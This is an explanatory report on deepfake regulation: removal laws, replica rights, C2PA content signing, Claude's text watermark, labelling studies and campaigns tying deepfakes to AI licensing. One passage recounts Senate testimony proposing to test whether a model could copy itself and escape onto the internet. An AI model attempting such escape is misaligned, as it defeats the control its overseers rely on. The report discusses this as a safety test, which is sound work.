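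Critics of the Take It Down Act got their best quotation from Trump, who told Congress in March 2025 that he would sign the bill and use it himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online". He may have been joking. A week earlier, someone had played a fake video of him kissing Musk's feet on screens at the housing department in Washington. The Act doesn't cover that video, since it defines an intimate image by nudity or sexual conduct. But in July 2025 *South Park* broadcast a realistic fake of Trump walking naked through a desert, which is both political satire and a nude image of a real person who did not consent. If a viewer posted the clip on X and Trump asked for its removal, X would have two days to decide whether the fake was realistic enough to count, and wrongly removing it would be less risky for the company than wrongly leaving it up.

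The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, one of the best-known organisations for victims, shares part of this concern. It has campaigned for laws against the abuse of intimate images for more than a decade, and it welcomed the criminal part but warned that the removal procedure was open to misuse and could hurt victims. It worried that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer agency that enforces the procedure, would go after companies the president disliked and spare his allies. Trump had dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

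Other advocates reply that the old arrangement was worse. Victims begged platforms for help and often heard nothing, which fits what Li Qiwei and colleagues found when they reported nudes to X. They add that a counter-notice would let an abuser put the picture back up and would reveal to him that his victim had complained. Removing a lawful image by mistake usually does less harm than leaving a nude of a schoolgirl up for a third day. These replies are strong for private people, who make up most of the victims, but they don't answer the concern about politicians, whose false requests would remove material that voters may need to see.

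### Enforcement since May 2026

The FTC began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May 2026. Shortly before, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026). X's inclusion is weak evidence against the fear that the agency would spare the president's allies, because a reminder carries no penalty.

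The FTC sent its first warnings to 12 companies that offer nudification tools. It said the companies appeared to be breaking the law because they gave people no way to request removal, though it noted in its template for the letters that they were not a formal finding of a violation. These companies are very different from the political satirists whom critics worried about. The warnings may not achieve much, because a teenager who makes a fake nude with such a tool can save it and send it to classmates, and deleting the company's copy would not remove theirs.

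NCOSE's *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) also reports the first seizures of website domains under the Act. NCOSE, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, lobbied for the law and briefed the FTC on enforcing it. The group, formerly called Morality in Media, campaigns against pornography in general, which is one reason civil-liberties groups fear that complaints will spread to lawful adult material.

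It is much harder to establish whether people have misused the procedure, because the Act does little to make misuse visible. It doesn't require a platform to tell the person who posted an image why it disappeared. The FTC's (2026) complaint website takes reports about platforms that ignored a valid request or have no request process, but neither category covers a platform that removed something lawful. Further advice from the agency in September, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), also concerns platforms that remove too little.

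Researchers learned about the abuse of copyright notices partly because companies such as Google share the notices with Lumen, a public database at Harvard. Platforms can hardly do the same with requests about people's nude pictures. The enforcement record shows that the FTC has started with plausible targets, but it can't show how many lawful posts platforms have removed. India's experience suggests that platforms facing short deadlines will use software to handle complaints. But the complaints in India came from officials, while in the United States they must come from the person in the picture or someone acting for them.

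### The NO FAKES Act

The NO FAKES Act began as a response to AI imitations of singers. In 2023 an anonymous producer released a song that used AI to imitate Drake and The Weeknd, and a group of senators led by Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, proposed a federal right over "digital replicas". They introduced the bill in 2024 and again, with changes, in April 2025.

Under the 2025 version, every person would control realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. The right could last up to 70 years after death, and heirs could inherit and license it. People could sue anyone who published an unauthorised replica, as well as companies whose products exist mainly to make such replicas. Platforms would have to remove a replica after a complaint and use digital fingerprints to keep identical copies from coming back. A complainant could also get a subpoena from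 a court clerk compelling a platform to identify the user who posted the replica.

That last provision connects the bill to surveillance as well as censorship. A clerk would issue the subpoena before a judge had decided whether the post was unlawful. A company that disliked an anonymous parody of its chief executive could learn the author's name by having the executive file a complaint. The author would find out only later, if ever, whether the parody was lawful. Copyright law already contains a similar subpoena power.

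In *The NO FAKES Act Could Silence Satire, Commentary, And News*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argues that the bill would make lawful speech easier to suppress. The bill's sponsors point to its exemptions for news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. They also included damages for knowingly false complaints, a safeguard that the Take It Down Act lacks.

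The exemptions are broad and would probably protect Kohls in court. But a platform would read the complaint long before a judge did, and would have to guess whether a cloned voice was satire or an unlicensed copy. Mendez objected to the label that California's exemption required. This bill requires no label, so his ruling would not settle the question. The bill's scope is a bigger problem, because impressions of politicians, singers and film stars are among the most common kinds of comedy, whereas nude deepfakes are rarely useful to public debate.

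Actors and record companies understandably want the bill, since a cloned voice can replace the person it came from. YouTube and OpenAI, whose products host or generate replicas, have also endorsed it, which doesn't fit the idea that officials are imposing control on a reluctant industry. Large firms may prefer a single national rule to a different one in each state, and they can afford the fingerprinting systems that would burden a smaller competitor.

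The 2024 bill expired without a vote. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation signed a letter urging the Senate Judiciary Committee not to advance the current version as drafted. Because the bill is not law, there is no enforcement record to test its critics' predictions. The closest evidence comes from copyright, where false and careless complaints are common even though the law provides for damages.

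### The narrower laws that critics accept

Many opponents of these measures would be content with the laws that predate deepfakes. Someone who clones an executive's voice to steal money commits fraud. Someone who fakes a confession can be liable for defamation, and a person whose face appears in an advertisement without permission can often sue under state privacy law. For elections, Mendez suggested limiting a ban to false statements about when, where or how to vote, or to fakes that actually interfere with voting. He also suggested letting only the candidates who were harmed sue. Some libertarians will accept a new offence if it requires an intent to coerce or harass, as Feeney's approval of Virginia's law on deepfake pornography shows.

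The Biden call is the obvious test because it was the kind of lie about voting that Mendez described. Existing rules led to a fine for the man behind it but no conviction, and a defamation suit would not have helped in the two days before the primary.

Existing law works worst for the victims of intimate deepfakes. Defamation depends on people believing a false statement, and classmates who share a fake nude often don't believe it's real. To sue, the girl in the picture has to identify whoever posted it and pay a lawyer, and the defendant may be a 15-year-old with no money. The lawsuit may also draw more attention to the image. Section 230 generally protects the platform, the only party that can remove the image quickly. A 2022 federal law lets people sue over intimate images shared without consent, but Congress wrote it with real pictures in mind. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal,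 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would give victims of sexual deepfakes a clear right to sue. This would help victims who can identify the person responsible and wait for a judgment.

Protecting victims is therefore a good reason for a removal duty, and a much better one than protecting elections, since a candidate can answer a fake in public and usually has journalists ready to listen. Congress could make the Take It Down Act safer for lawful speech without delaying removals. It could require platforms to tell people why their posts were removed and let them object. The image would stay down until a person had reviewed it, so a victim would lose nothing, and a politician who complained about a cartoon would have to persuade the reviewer that it was an intimate image. Congress could also exempt satire of public officials.

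## Do signing and labelling rules make people traceable?

The marks that European and Californian law require on AI-generated content identify the tool, not the person who used it. India's and China's rules come closer to identifying people. An Indian platform may hand a user's identity to someone who complains about a deepfake, and Chinese users must register with online services under their real names. Photographers who sign genuine pictures run a different risk, because a signed file can show when and where they took the picture.

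### How signing works

Most signing follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others set up in 2021. Google, Meta and Amazon have since joined. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a study for the American research group World Privacy Forum, describes the signing process in detail.

1. A camera or editing program computes a hash of the file, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash.
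2. The program writes statements about the file, such as the camera model, the time and place, or the fact that someone cropped the picture or altered it with AI.
3. It bundles these statements with the hash and signs the bundle with a secret key. The result is called a manifest. It usually sits inside the file but can also be kept on a server.
4. A certificate accompanies the signature. In it, a certificate authority (a company that checks who controls a key) vouches for the signer.
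5. A viewer's checking program recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks for the certificate authority on C2PA's list of trusted ones.

If someone later edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program adds its own manifest, so the file builds up a history.

The signer is normally a device or a program. Early versions of the C2PA standard could name people, but C2PA removed human identities from the core standard in January 2024. A month later a separate group, CAWG, began work on *Identity Assertion*, an optional extension that ties a named person to a particular file.

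A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the record since it was signed. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that it can't show that the scene was real, or reveal events that nobody recorded. In *C2PA Investigations* (Bray, 2025), the software developer Tim Bray examined a friend's picture, taken with a Leica M11-P, the first consumer camera to sign its photographs. The record gave the wrong date because the friend hadn't set the camera's clock. A signing camera will also put a valid signature on a photograph of a deepfake shown on a screen.

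A watermark is a pattern in the pixels, sound or words themselves, so it can survive a screenshot that would discard a manifest. It holds much less information than a manifest, and often only the company with the key can read it. A watermark can also carry a short code that links to the full manifest on a server.

### A photograph from a protest

Suppose a woman uses a Google Pixel 10, whose camera app signs every photograph, to photograph police beating a man at a protest. The file records that a camera took the picture and when, but it doesn't contain her name. If she has left location tagging on, it also records the location.

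The signature could still give her away if her phone used the same key every time. Police could compare the protest picture with a holiday picture she had posted under her own name, and see that the same phone took both. Lynch and Hanna (2025), who work on the feature at Google, write in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google avoids this by using a new key and certificate for each photograph. They say that neither Google nor anyone else could use the credentials to link her pictures to her or to each other.

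That promise depends partly on Google's conduct. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) notes that the authority that issues a certificate can always recognise it later, even if it issues a new one for every picture. Google issues the Pixel certificates itself. It says that it checks the phone without asking for a user account, and that it doesn't log internet addresses that could link a certificate to a person. So the mathematics protects her from a stranger with a checking program, but she is safe from a government that pressures Google only because Google keeps no log. Paquin, a cryptographer at Microsoft, has built prototypes that would hide the signer from the issuer too, but current checking programs can't read their output.

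Before posting the picture, she crops it and blurs a bystander's face. If her editing program supports the standard, it records both changes. She can delete some of the recorded details, including the location, but not the list of edits, and a note that she deleted something stays in the file. C2PA's documents warn that a copy of the deleted information may survive on a server. Some programs also save a thumbnail of the earlier version, which could show the face she blurred.

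She can leave her name out, or add it if she wants credit or wants a court to believe her. Bray added his name to one of his own pictures, and SoftwareSeni's *C2PA Identity Assertions and the Privacy Risks of Content Credentials* quotes the result. Adobe vouched that LinkedIn vouched that Clear, an identity-checking company, had seen a government ID in Bray's name, and anyone who received the file could read this.

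Most of this disappears when she posts the picture. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a picture viewed on Instagram or X carried no verifiable record of its origin, even if the camera had signed it. The record might still be recoverable, since the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions* explains that someone could use a watermark, or a fingerprint computed from the image, to look up a stored manifest. But the police could find her more easily by asking the platform who owns the account.

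She may also have reason to want the record kept. Tech Policy Press describes a genuine photograph of a protest in Tehran that someone had altered with an editing tool. Opponents of the protesters used AI detection results against them. A signed record of the original and the alteration would have let people check what was real. A photographer in her position wants viewers to trust the file without learning who made it. The standard allows that if the phone's maker has designed for it and the law doesn't require more disclosure.

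### What the laws require

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI systems to put a machine-readable mark on their output, whether text, images, audio or video. Systems already on sale had until 2 December, according to *Anthropic Will Embed Watermarks in AI Outputs* (Carpenter, 2026). A voluntary code of practice, signed by about 190 organisations, gives the details. The Act also requires people who use AI professionally to put a visible label on deepfakes. This rule doesn't cover personal use, as IPTC (2026), the standards body for news publishers, notes.

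Neither duty requires the mark to name a user. The larger problem is how much the labelling duty covers. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers realistic fakes of "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" (quoted in Zolynski, *Deepfakes and Transparency Obligations*, 2026), so an invented view of a real street could count. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would require a label even where nobody meant to deceive, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In June, broadcasters protested that this would put warnings on trustworthy journalism (EBU, *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations*, 2026).

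California's AI Transparency Act came into force on the same day. It applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio but not text. Each file must contain a hidden mark giving the company, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads the marks without revealing personal data. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must include a similar mark giving the device model and the time. Users can switch this mark off.

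India's rules, which took effect in February along with the three-hour removal deadline, require permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Platforms must not let anyone remove the identifier, and users of large platforms must declare whether their uploads are synthetic. The identifier points to the platform or tool that handled the file, not to how someone made or changed it, according to *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) by WITNESS, a human-rights group that trains people to document abuses on video. The group objects that the rules don't protect against linking an identifier to an account.

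A separate clause in India's rules makes users more directly traceable. It lets a platform disclose a user's identity to anyone who claims to be a victim of the user's synthetic media, or to someone acting for that person. The disclosure must comply with other law, but the platform need not warn the user first, and no court has to approve it. The clause was not in the October 2025 draft. It would help a woman find out who made a fake nude of her, but, like the subpoena in the NO FAKES Act, it could also unmask a satirist.

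China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. The hidden label contains the service provider's name or code and a number for the item. Platforms check uploads for it, and users must declare AI content when they post. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the provider must then record who received it and keep the record for at least six months. The 2023 rules on deep synthesis also require providers to verify each user's real identity, for instance with a phone number or identity card.

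| Law | Does the mark identify the tool? | Does it identify the file? | Can it lead to the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In practice, usually the company | Not required | Not through the mark |
| California | Yes: company, system and version | Yes, by a unique identifier | Only if the company keeps records that match the identifier to a user |
| India | Yes: the platform or tool | Yes, by a permanent identifier | Yes, if the platform looks up the account; it may tell a complainant |
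| China | Yes: the service provider | Yes, by a content number | Yes, through a real-name account |

A stranger cannot tell whose file it is from the number embedded in it, but the company that issued the number may know. The dots on colour printouts work the same way, since a serial number leads to a person only if someone recorded who bought the printer. California and China both require similar information in a file, but Chinese law also requires the records that link the number to a name.

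### The dispute over Claude's watermark

In the second week of August 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude models would watermark their text. The change covered every model launched from 2 August onwards, in every country. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* shows that by early December the company had extended watermarking to many older models. Images and other files get a C2PA manifest instead, which records only that Claude made or processed them.

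A language model writes one word (or part of a word) at a time, and often several choices would do equally well. Normally a random number determines which one the model picks. With Claude's watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the pick instead, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The method is a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Readers can't see a difference, but someone with the key can check how often the words match those the method would produce.

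In a simplified version, the key chooses between two equally good words each time. Text that Claude didn't write will agree with the key about half the time. If 14 of the 20 choices in a short passage agree, that is weak evidence that Claude wrote it, because at least 14 would agree by chance about 6% of the time. With 100 choices, at least 70 would agree by chance in only about one passage in 25,000. The method therefore works badly on short texts and on code, where there are few free choices.

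Many users were furious. Slashdot quotes reports that dozens said they were cancelling their subscriptions, and that others feared a permanent "scarlet letter" on anything they wrote with AI. But Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* quotes a commenter who thought only liars would object.

Techdirt founder Mike Masnick made the most careful case against the watermark in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (Masnick, 2026), arguing that the EU had legislated against a threat that never really arrived. He had no sympathy for people who wanted to cheat, but he worried that a watermark reduces every kind of AI use to a yes or no, and that people who dislike AI will use it to accuse writers who had only asked for help with editing. He noted that the EU's code doesn't require marks on text that a model merely corrected or translated, yet Anthropic marks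 such text too.

According to Anthropic, if Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation, there may be too little watermark to detect, because nearly all the words are still the writer's. But if Claude translates someone's essay from Tagalog into English, it chooses every word, so the text will carry a full watermark even though every idea is the writer's. OpenAI built a text watermark but never released it, partly for fear of stigmatising people who use AI to write in a second language, as rokosbas recounts in *Anthropic Stamps Every Claude Sentence*.

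Masnick is only partly right about where the rule came from. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, required people to disclose deepfakes but did not require companies to mark all AI output. Legislators added that duty in 2023, after ChatGPT became popular, and the Act's preamble cites fraud and the deception of consumers as well as misinformation. Labelling entered the law because of alarm about deepfakes and was extended to text because of alarm about chatbots. The Act's definition of a deepfake excludes text, so concern about deepfakes alone would not have led to a watermark in Claude's text.

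Anthropic said it applied the marks worldwide because it had no "durable" way to limit them to one region. Masnick found this hard to believe, since websites routinely block visitors by country. But an American company can build Claude into a product for European customers, and Anthropic may not know where the readers are. John Gruber went further, suggesting on his blog Daring Fireball (*Linked List*, 2026) that Anthropic and Google wanted the watermarks for themselves, to avoid training future models on AI-written text.

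Gruber's theory applies the strong claim, that the official reason is a pretext, to companies instead of governments. Google's case gives it some support, because Google was watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot before European law required it to. Anthropic, however, began watermarking when the legal requirement took effect, and had signed the code of practice the month before. The watermark may well help Anthropic filter training data, but that benefit is weak evidence of its motive.

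The watermark itself does not make Claude's users traceable. Anthropic says that neither the pattern nor the key contains anything about a user, an organisation or a chat. But selected groups, including law enforcement, can use its detection service. Police with an anonymous leaflet could learn that Claude had probably written it, and would then know to ask Anthropic for account records. This would give them a small lead that a leaflet written by hand would not.

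The watermark is most likely to harm people who have already put their names to their work, such as a student, job applicant or freelance writer whose reader treats it as proof of cheating. Someone determined to hide AI use can remove the watermark by completely rewriting the text. CREATe, a British research centre on copyright, reports that a developer quickly released a tool for removing it.

### Privacy, exclusion and forgery

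The most serious privacy objection to signing is that governments could make the optional parts compulsory. C2PA's own *Initial Adoption Assessment* lists laws that force journalists to identify themselves in what they post among the possible harms. Another C2PA document, which Kaye and Dixon quote, describes a hypothetical government that issues a digital certificate to every citizen and then uses signatures to persecute reporters.

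Leonard Rosenthol, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, told Kaye and Dixon that anyone can mandate particular uses of the standard. He recommends that governments not write such details into law. C2PA also says that creators opt in and can redact sensitive statements, and that identity is no longer part of the core standard. These measures protect people where using the standard is voluntary, but a government that wanted names could require the identity extension, and C2PA has no power to stop it.

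WITNESS supports open standards of this kind but wants personal information left out by default. Its presentation on C2PA's harms gives the example of an activist who forgets to remove the location from a file and becomes a target, and compares this with the case of John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur who was hiding from the Belize police in 2012. Journalists travelling with him published a photograph whose ordinary metadata included GPS coordinates, showing that he was in Guatemala. The authorities there soon detained him.

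The McAfee case is good evidence that data in a photograph can expose someone, but his picture had no signature, and phones had been adding such data to photographs for years. Critics of C2PA rely mainly on precedents like this and on hypothetical scenarios. They warn about what signing makes possible, and their evidence is weaker than the record of deleted posts in India. There is no famous case of someone being traced through a signature, but that is only weak evidence of safety, because an investigator who found someone this way might never say so, and few people have owned signing cameras for long.

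Signing can also harm people who don't sign. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the sensible view that a manifest is evidence but its absence is not. But Kaye and Dixon found that the standard's design treats a missing or unrecognised signature as a break in the chain, which can count against a file. Google now prefers to divide media into files that come with proof of how they were made and files that don't. Paquin expects platforms to start favouring signed files, much as browsers came to favour secure websites.

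If he is right, the list of trusted signers will matter a great deal. C2PA lets anyone use the specification without joining, but a product must pass its evaluation to get a signing certificate. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* acknowledges that small and open-source tools may struggle to get onto the list. One camera maker told customers that it would offer signing only to selected media organisations. Platforms would then treat a genuine picture from a freelance photographer with an old phone as doubtful.

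More fundamentally, forensic specialists argue that the signatures aren't reliable enough to justify such rules. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) tested the specifications and several checking programs in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They found that an attacker could replace a file's trusted timestamp undetected, and that programs sometimes disagreed about the same picture. In one case, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but more than six months later Adobe's checker still showed the signature as valid, while another program showed it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

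Horshack faked credentials without breaking modern cryptography, which C2PA's website says would be necessary. He got a genuine camera to sign something it shouldn't have.

Some of these weaknesses come from efforts to protect privacy. The standard makes it optional to check for revoked certificates, because a program that asks the issuer about a certificate reveals which file someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that programs could download a list of all revoked certificates instead, which reveals much less, but the standard forbids this. On the Pixel 10 Pro, the signature leaves the GPS location unprotected so that users, such as the woman at the protest, can delete it later. The researchers found that anyone, including the police, could also insert a false location, and that a checking program would display it.

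Golaszewski and colleagues propose signing the location separately, so that a user could delete it but nobody could forge it. They say that the Pixel and version 2.3 of the standard (January 2026) adopted some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 (April) addressed none of the rest. So privacy and security conflict less than C2PA's current design implies, and better engineering could improve both.

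### Do labels help viewers?

Feeney objects that bad actors will remove compulsory labels, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in 2024 that the same is true of watermarks. A rule can still be useful if it helps viewers judge everything else. Experiments suggest that labels change what people believe, but sometimes make those beliefs less accurate.

In a 2024 study, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated a headline as less accurate, and were less willing to share it, if it had an "AI-generated" label. The effect was the same whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. Readers took the label, which described how the headline was produced, as a weak hint about whether it was true. Its effect was about a third as large as that of a label marking the headline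 as false.

In 2023, K. J. Kevin Feng and colleagues tested provenance records with 595 American and British participants, using a simulated social media feed. One of the researchers, Andy Parsons, runs Adobe's work on content authenticity. The records often made people trust deceptive pictures less, as the designers hoped. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some people stopped believing honest pictures. This matters more because Golaszewski found that an image signed by Arizona's secretary of state in a pilot project passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

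Labelling only some AI content can also make fakes from tools that add no mark more believable. Lynch and Hanna cite research on the "implied truth effect", in which people who see some content labelled as AI conclude that everything else is real. This effect is the best argument for signing ordinary photographs as well, but that change would also bring the most people into the system. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), a review by Australian fact-checking researchers, leaves open whether Europe's new labels will stop people being misled.

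In 2024 Meta wrongly labelled real photographs "Made with AI" because photographers had edited them with Photoshop tools that left an AI marker in the file, sometimes only to remove a speck of dust. Photographers complained, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info" that July. Anyone shown in a mislabelled photograph could have cited the label to dismiss the picture as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

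More often viewers see no label. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with C2PA credentials to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers about its origin, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. Goedecke, a software engineer, found that sending a signed image through Facebook's messages removes its manifest. He says the manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to each file, which is expensive for a company that stores billions of them. He doubts that platforms will keep it unless a law makes them.

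California has passed such a law. From January 2027, large platforms there must look for provenance data that follows a recognised standard, show users that it exists, and stop knowingly removing it. This could make labels far more useful, since they currently vanish before most people see a picture. But platforms that strip this data also accidentally protect photographers who carelessly leave personal details in it, and that protection would end. Legislators seem to have anticipated this, because the ban on removal covers only data that can't reasonably be associated with a particular user. A platform could keep the camera model and delete the photographer's name, but it would have to separate the two in every file, and everyone who saw the picture could see any personal data it kept by mistake.

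## Have deepfakes been used to argue for control of AI models?

Yes. In 2023 a US senator opened a hearing on licensing AI with a clone of his own voice, and in 2024 groups mainly concerned with catastrophic AI risk campaigned to make developers liable for deepfakes. But only one government has demanded model licensing (official permission before anyone builds, releases or offers an AI model) partly because of deepfakes, and it dropped the demand within two weeks. Legislators have mostly banned particular uses instead, above all nudification tools.

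### The US Senate's licensing proposals

Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, opened a hearing on AI on 16 May 2023 by playing a recording that sounded like him. Software trained on his speeches had produced the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. He asked the audience to imagine that the fake had endorsed Ukraine's surrender or Vladimir Putin's leadership.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, then proposed a government agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He suggested testing, for example, whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet. He was calmer about fake pictures, saying that people had learned to distrust photographs after Photoshop appeared, though he expected a much stronger version of the same problem. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed about licensing and told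 the senators to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

That September, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, published a one-page framework for a law. An independent body would license companies that developed general-purpose models as sophisticated as GPT-4, or models for risky uses such as facial recognition. Other parts of the framework would ban sexual deepfakes made without consent, let victims sue AI companies, and require watermarks or similar disclosures. A fake voice had helped draw attention to the hearing, but the senators did not give deepfakes as the reason for licences.

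Congress never passed the framework. In 2025, the same two senators introduced a bill to make developers submit their most advanced models for government testing, and they stressed the risks of loss of control and weapons.

### "Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain"

The campaign to hold developers responsible for deepfakes began in earnest in February 2024, with an open letter organised by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. The "supply chain" in its title, *Disrupting the Deepfake Supply Chain*, means the companies that build image and voice generators, the businesses that offer them to the public, and the people who make and spread the fakes.

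The signatories defined a deepfake as an AI-generated voice, image or video that is non-consensual or grossly misleading and that a reasonable person would mistake for real. They excluded slight alterations and satire that is easy to recognise as synthetic. They asked governments for three things:

1. to make all deepfake child pornography a crime, even when the children are fictional;
2. to punish anyone who knowingly creates harmful deepfakes or helps to spread them;
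3. to require developers and distributors to stop their audio and visual products from making harmful deepfakes, and to hold them liable if the safeguards are too easy to get round.

The Supreme Court's 2002 ruling on images that only appear to show children would make it hard for American legislators to enact the first demand in full. Only the third demand would control models. It would do so through liability rather than licensing, so a company could release what it liked but would be liable for the results.

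The letter had just over 300 signatures when PR Newswire carried the announcement. Two days later it had more than 850, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Stakeholders Call to Outlaw Deepfakes* (2024). Some of the signatories support the suspicion that the campaign was about more than deepfakes. Critch had co-founded an organisation that funds work on human extinction risks, and Silicon UK's *Open Letter Urges AI Deepfake Regulation* lists Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who has funded much of the research on such risks. But the letter was also signed by the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who had both spent years arguing that fears of superintelligent AI were overblown. They presumably signed because they were worried about deepfakes.

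### ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute

Two groups, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, turned the idea into a longer campaign. ControlAI, based in London, now campaigns mainly against superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, is best known for its March 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

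*Disrupting The Deepfake Supply Chain* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that it is easier to regulate the few companies that supply AI systems than the billions of people who can use products built on them. Under its proposal, a developer would have to show that its model could not generate sexual deepfakes or fraudulent content, that users could not easily get round the safeguards, and that the training data contained no illegal material. ControlAI compares this to the way governments fight child abuse images and malware. The comparison is loose, because those laws mostly punish people who make or spread the material and do not require camera manufacturers to prove that their cameras can't photograph abuse.

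Some evidence supports the argument about the top of the chain. When xAI restricted Grok's image edits in January 2026, one company's decision affected every user of X. In May 2025 Mr Deepfakes, the largest site for deepfake pornography, closed for good after a single service provider stopped working with it. But image generation is less concentrated in a few companies than the argument suggests. In 2025 researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute found nearly 35,000 downloadable models that users had adapted to depict particular people, almost all of them women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures. The adapted models are based on a small number of openly released originals, so a rule on developers might have helped before those came out, but it can't recall them now.

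Some of the campaign's supporting claims were poor. Both groups cited Onfido's misleading 3,000% figure for deepfake fraud. In a post dated 31 January 2024, ControlAI also wrote that no laws effectively targeted deepfakes. A British law making it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent took effect that day.

Critics suspect that advocacy groups used concern about deepfakes as a popular route to wider control of AI, and they can cite the groups' own records. ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* dates the campaign from December 2023 to June 2024, between a campaign to keep strict rules for large general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act and one on superintelligence. ControlAI moved on well before the harm had peaked. The group lists among its achievements a coalition "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere" that backed its policies. The Future of Life Institute's *Combatting Deepfakes*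 lists the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women, an American feminist group, as members of its coalition. It also describes making developers accountable as addressing "the core cause of the problem".

Better evidence came later in 2024. In September, The Verge reported that SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women were urging Governor Newsom to sign California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against disasters such as mass deaths or attacks on infrastructure. So at least two members of the coalition against deepfakes went on to support a bill about catastrophic risk, as a strategist at the Future of Life Institute might have hoped. They may have done so for their own reasons. SAG-AFTRA's actors, for example, had just been through a long strike that was partly about AI.

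These groups had published their wider aims, so none of this makes the deepfake campaign a pretext. In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute called for new regulators, liability for AI harms, and watermarks. ControlAI's draft laws concerned deepfakes and would have helped victims whatever its staff thought about superintelligence. The 64 British legislators who endorsed its campaign ranged from John McDonnell on the left of the Labour Party to Miriam Cates on the right of the Conservatives, and it seems unlikely that all of them overlooked a hidden licensing scheme. It is fairer to say that people with a general worry about AI chose to campaign on the part of it that others already cared about, as most political movements do.

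### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the American economist Bruce Yandle offered a theory of why some regulations succeed, using the example of laws in many southern states against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for them. Bootleggers, who didn't need to meet with the Baptists, had a financial reason to keep the laws in place because the laws closed their legal competitors one day a week.

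Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests heavily in AI, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" argument to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are the heads of AI companies, who would profit if licensing protected them from start-ups and openly released models. He called the alarm over AI a moral panic and predicted that the bootleggers would win. He cited as a precedent the banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the largest banks became larger.

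A licence favours big firms because much of its cost is the same for everyone. If testing, lawyers and paperwork cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $20 million spends 50%.

Openly released models would be worse off still. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, fix faults or switch the model off. A developer can do none of this once the model is published for anyone to download, and users with modest skills can remove the safeguards. Removing them from early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion took a small change to the code. A regulator who required developers to keep control of their models would in effect forbid them to publish. ControlAI's demand that safeguards should not be easy to get round would have a similar effect, even without licensing.

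In June 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Meta about the release of its LLaMA model. They complained that LLaMA would write a letter pretending to be someone's son in need of money, a request ChatGPT refused. Their example involved impersonation, but only in text. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency weighed the risks of openly released models, including sexual deepfakes, and recommended against restricting such models for the time being.

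Andreessen was right that some large companies wanted licences in 2023. Microsoft endorsed the idea in the same month as Altman. But the theory fits later events less well. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". No AI company obviously stood to profit from the campaign against deepfakes, either. SAG-AFTRA came closest to having such an interest, but actors would gain from a ban on unauthorised replicas, not from a licence for model developers.

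Andreessen, a prominent opponent of controls on AI models, also wrote that people worried about fake videos should build systems that verify real people and real content with cryptographic signatures. Some civil-liberties critics, however, regard signing as a step towards surveillance.

### Bans on nudification tools

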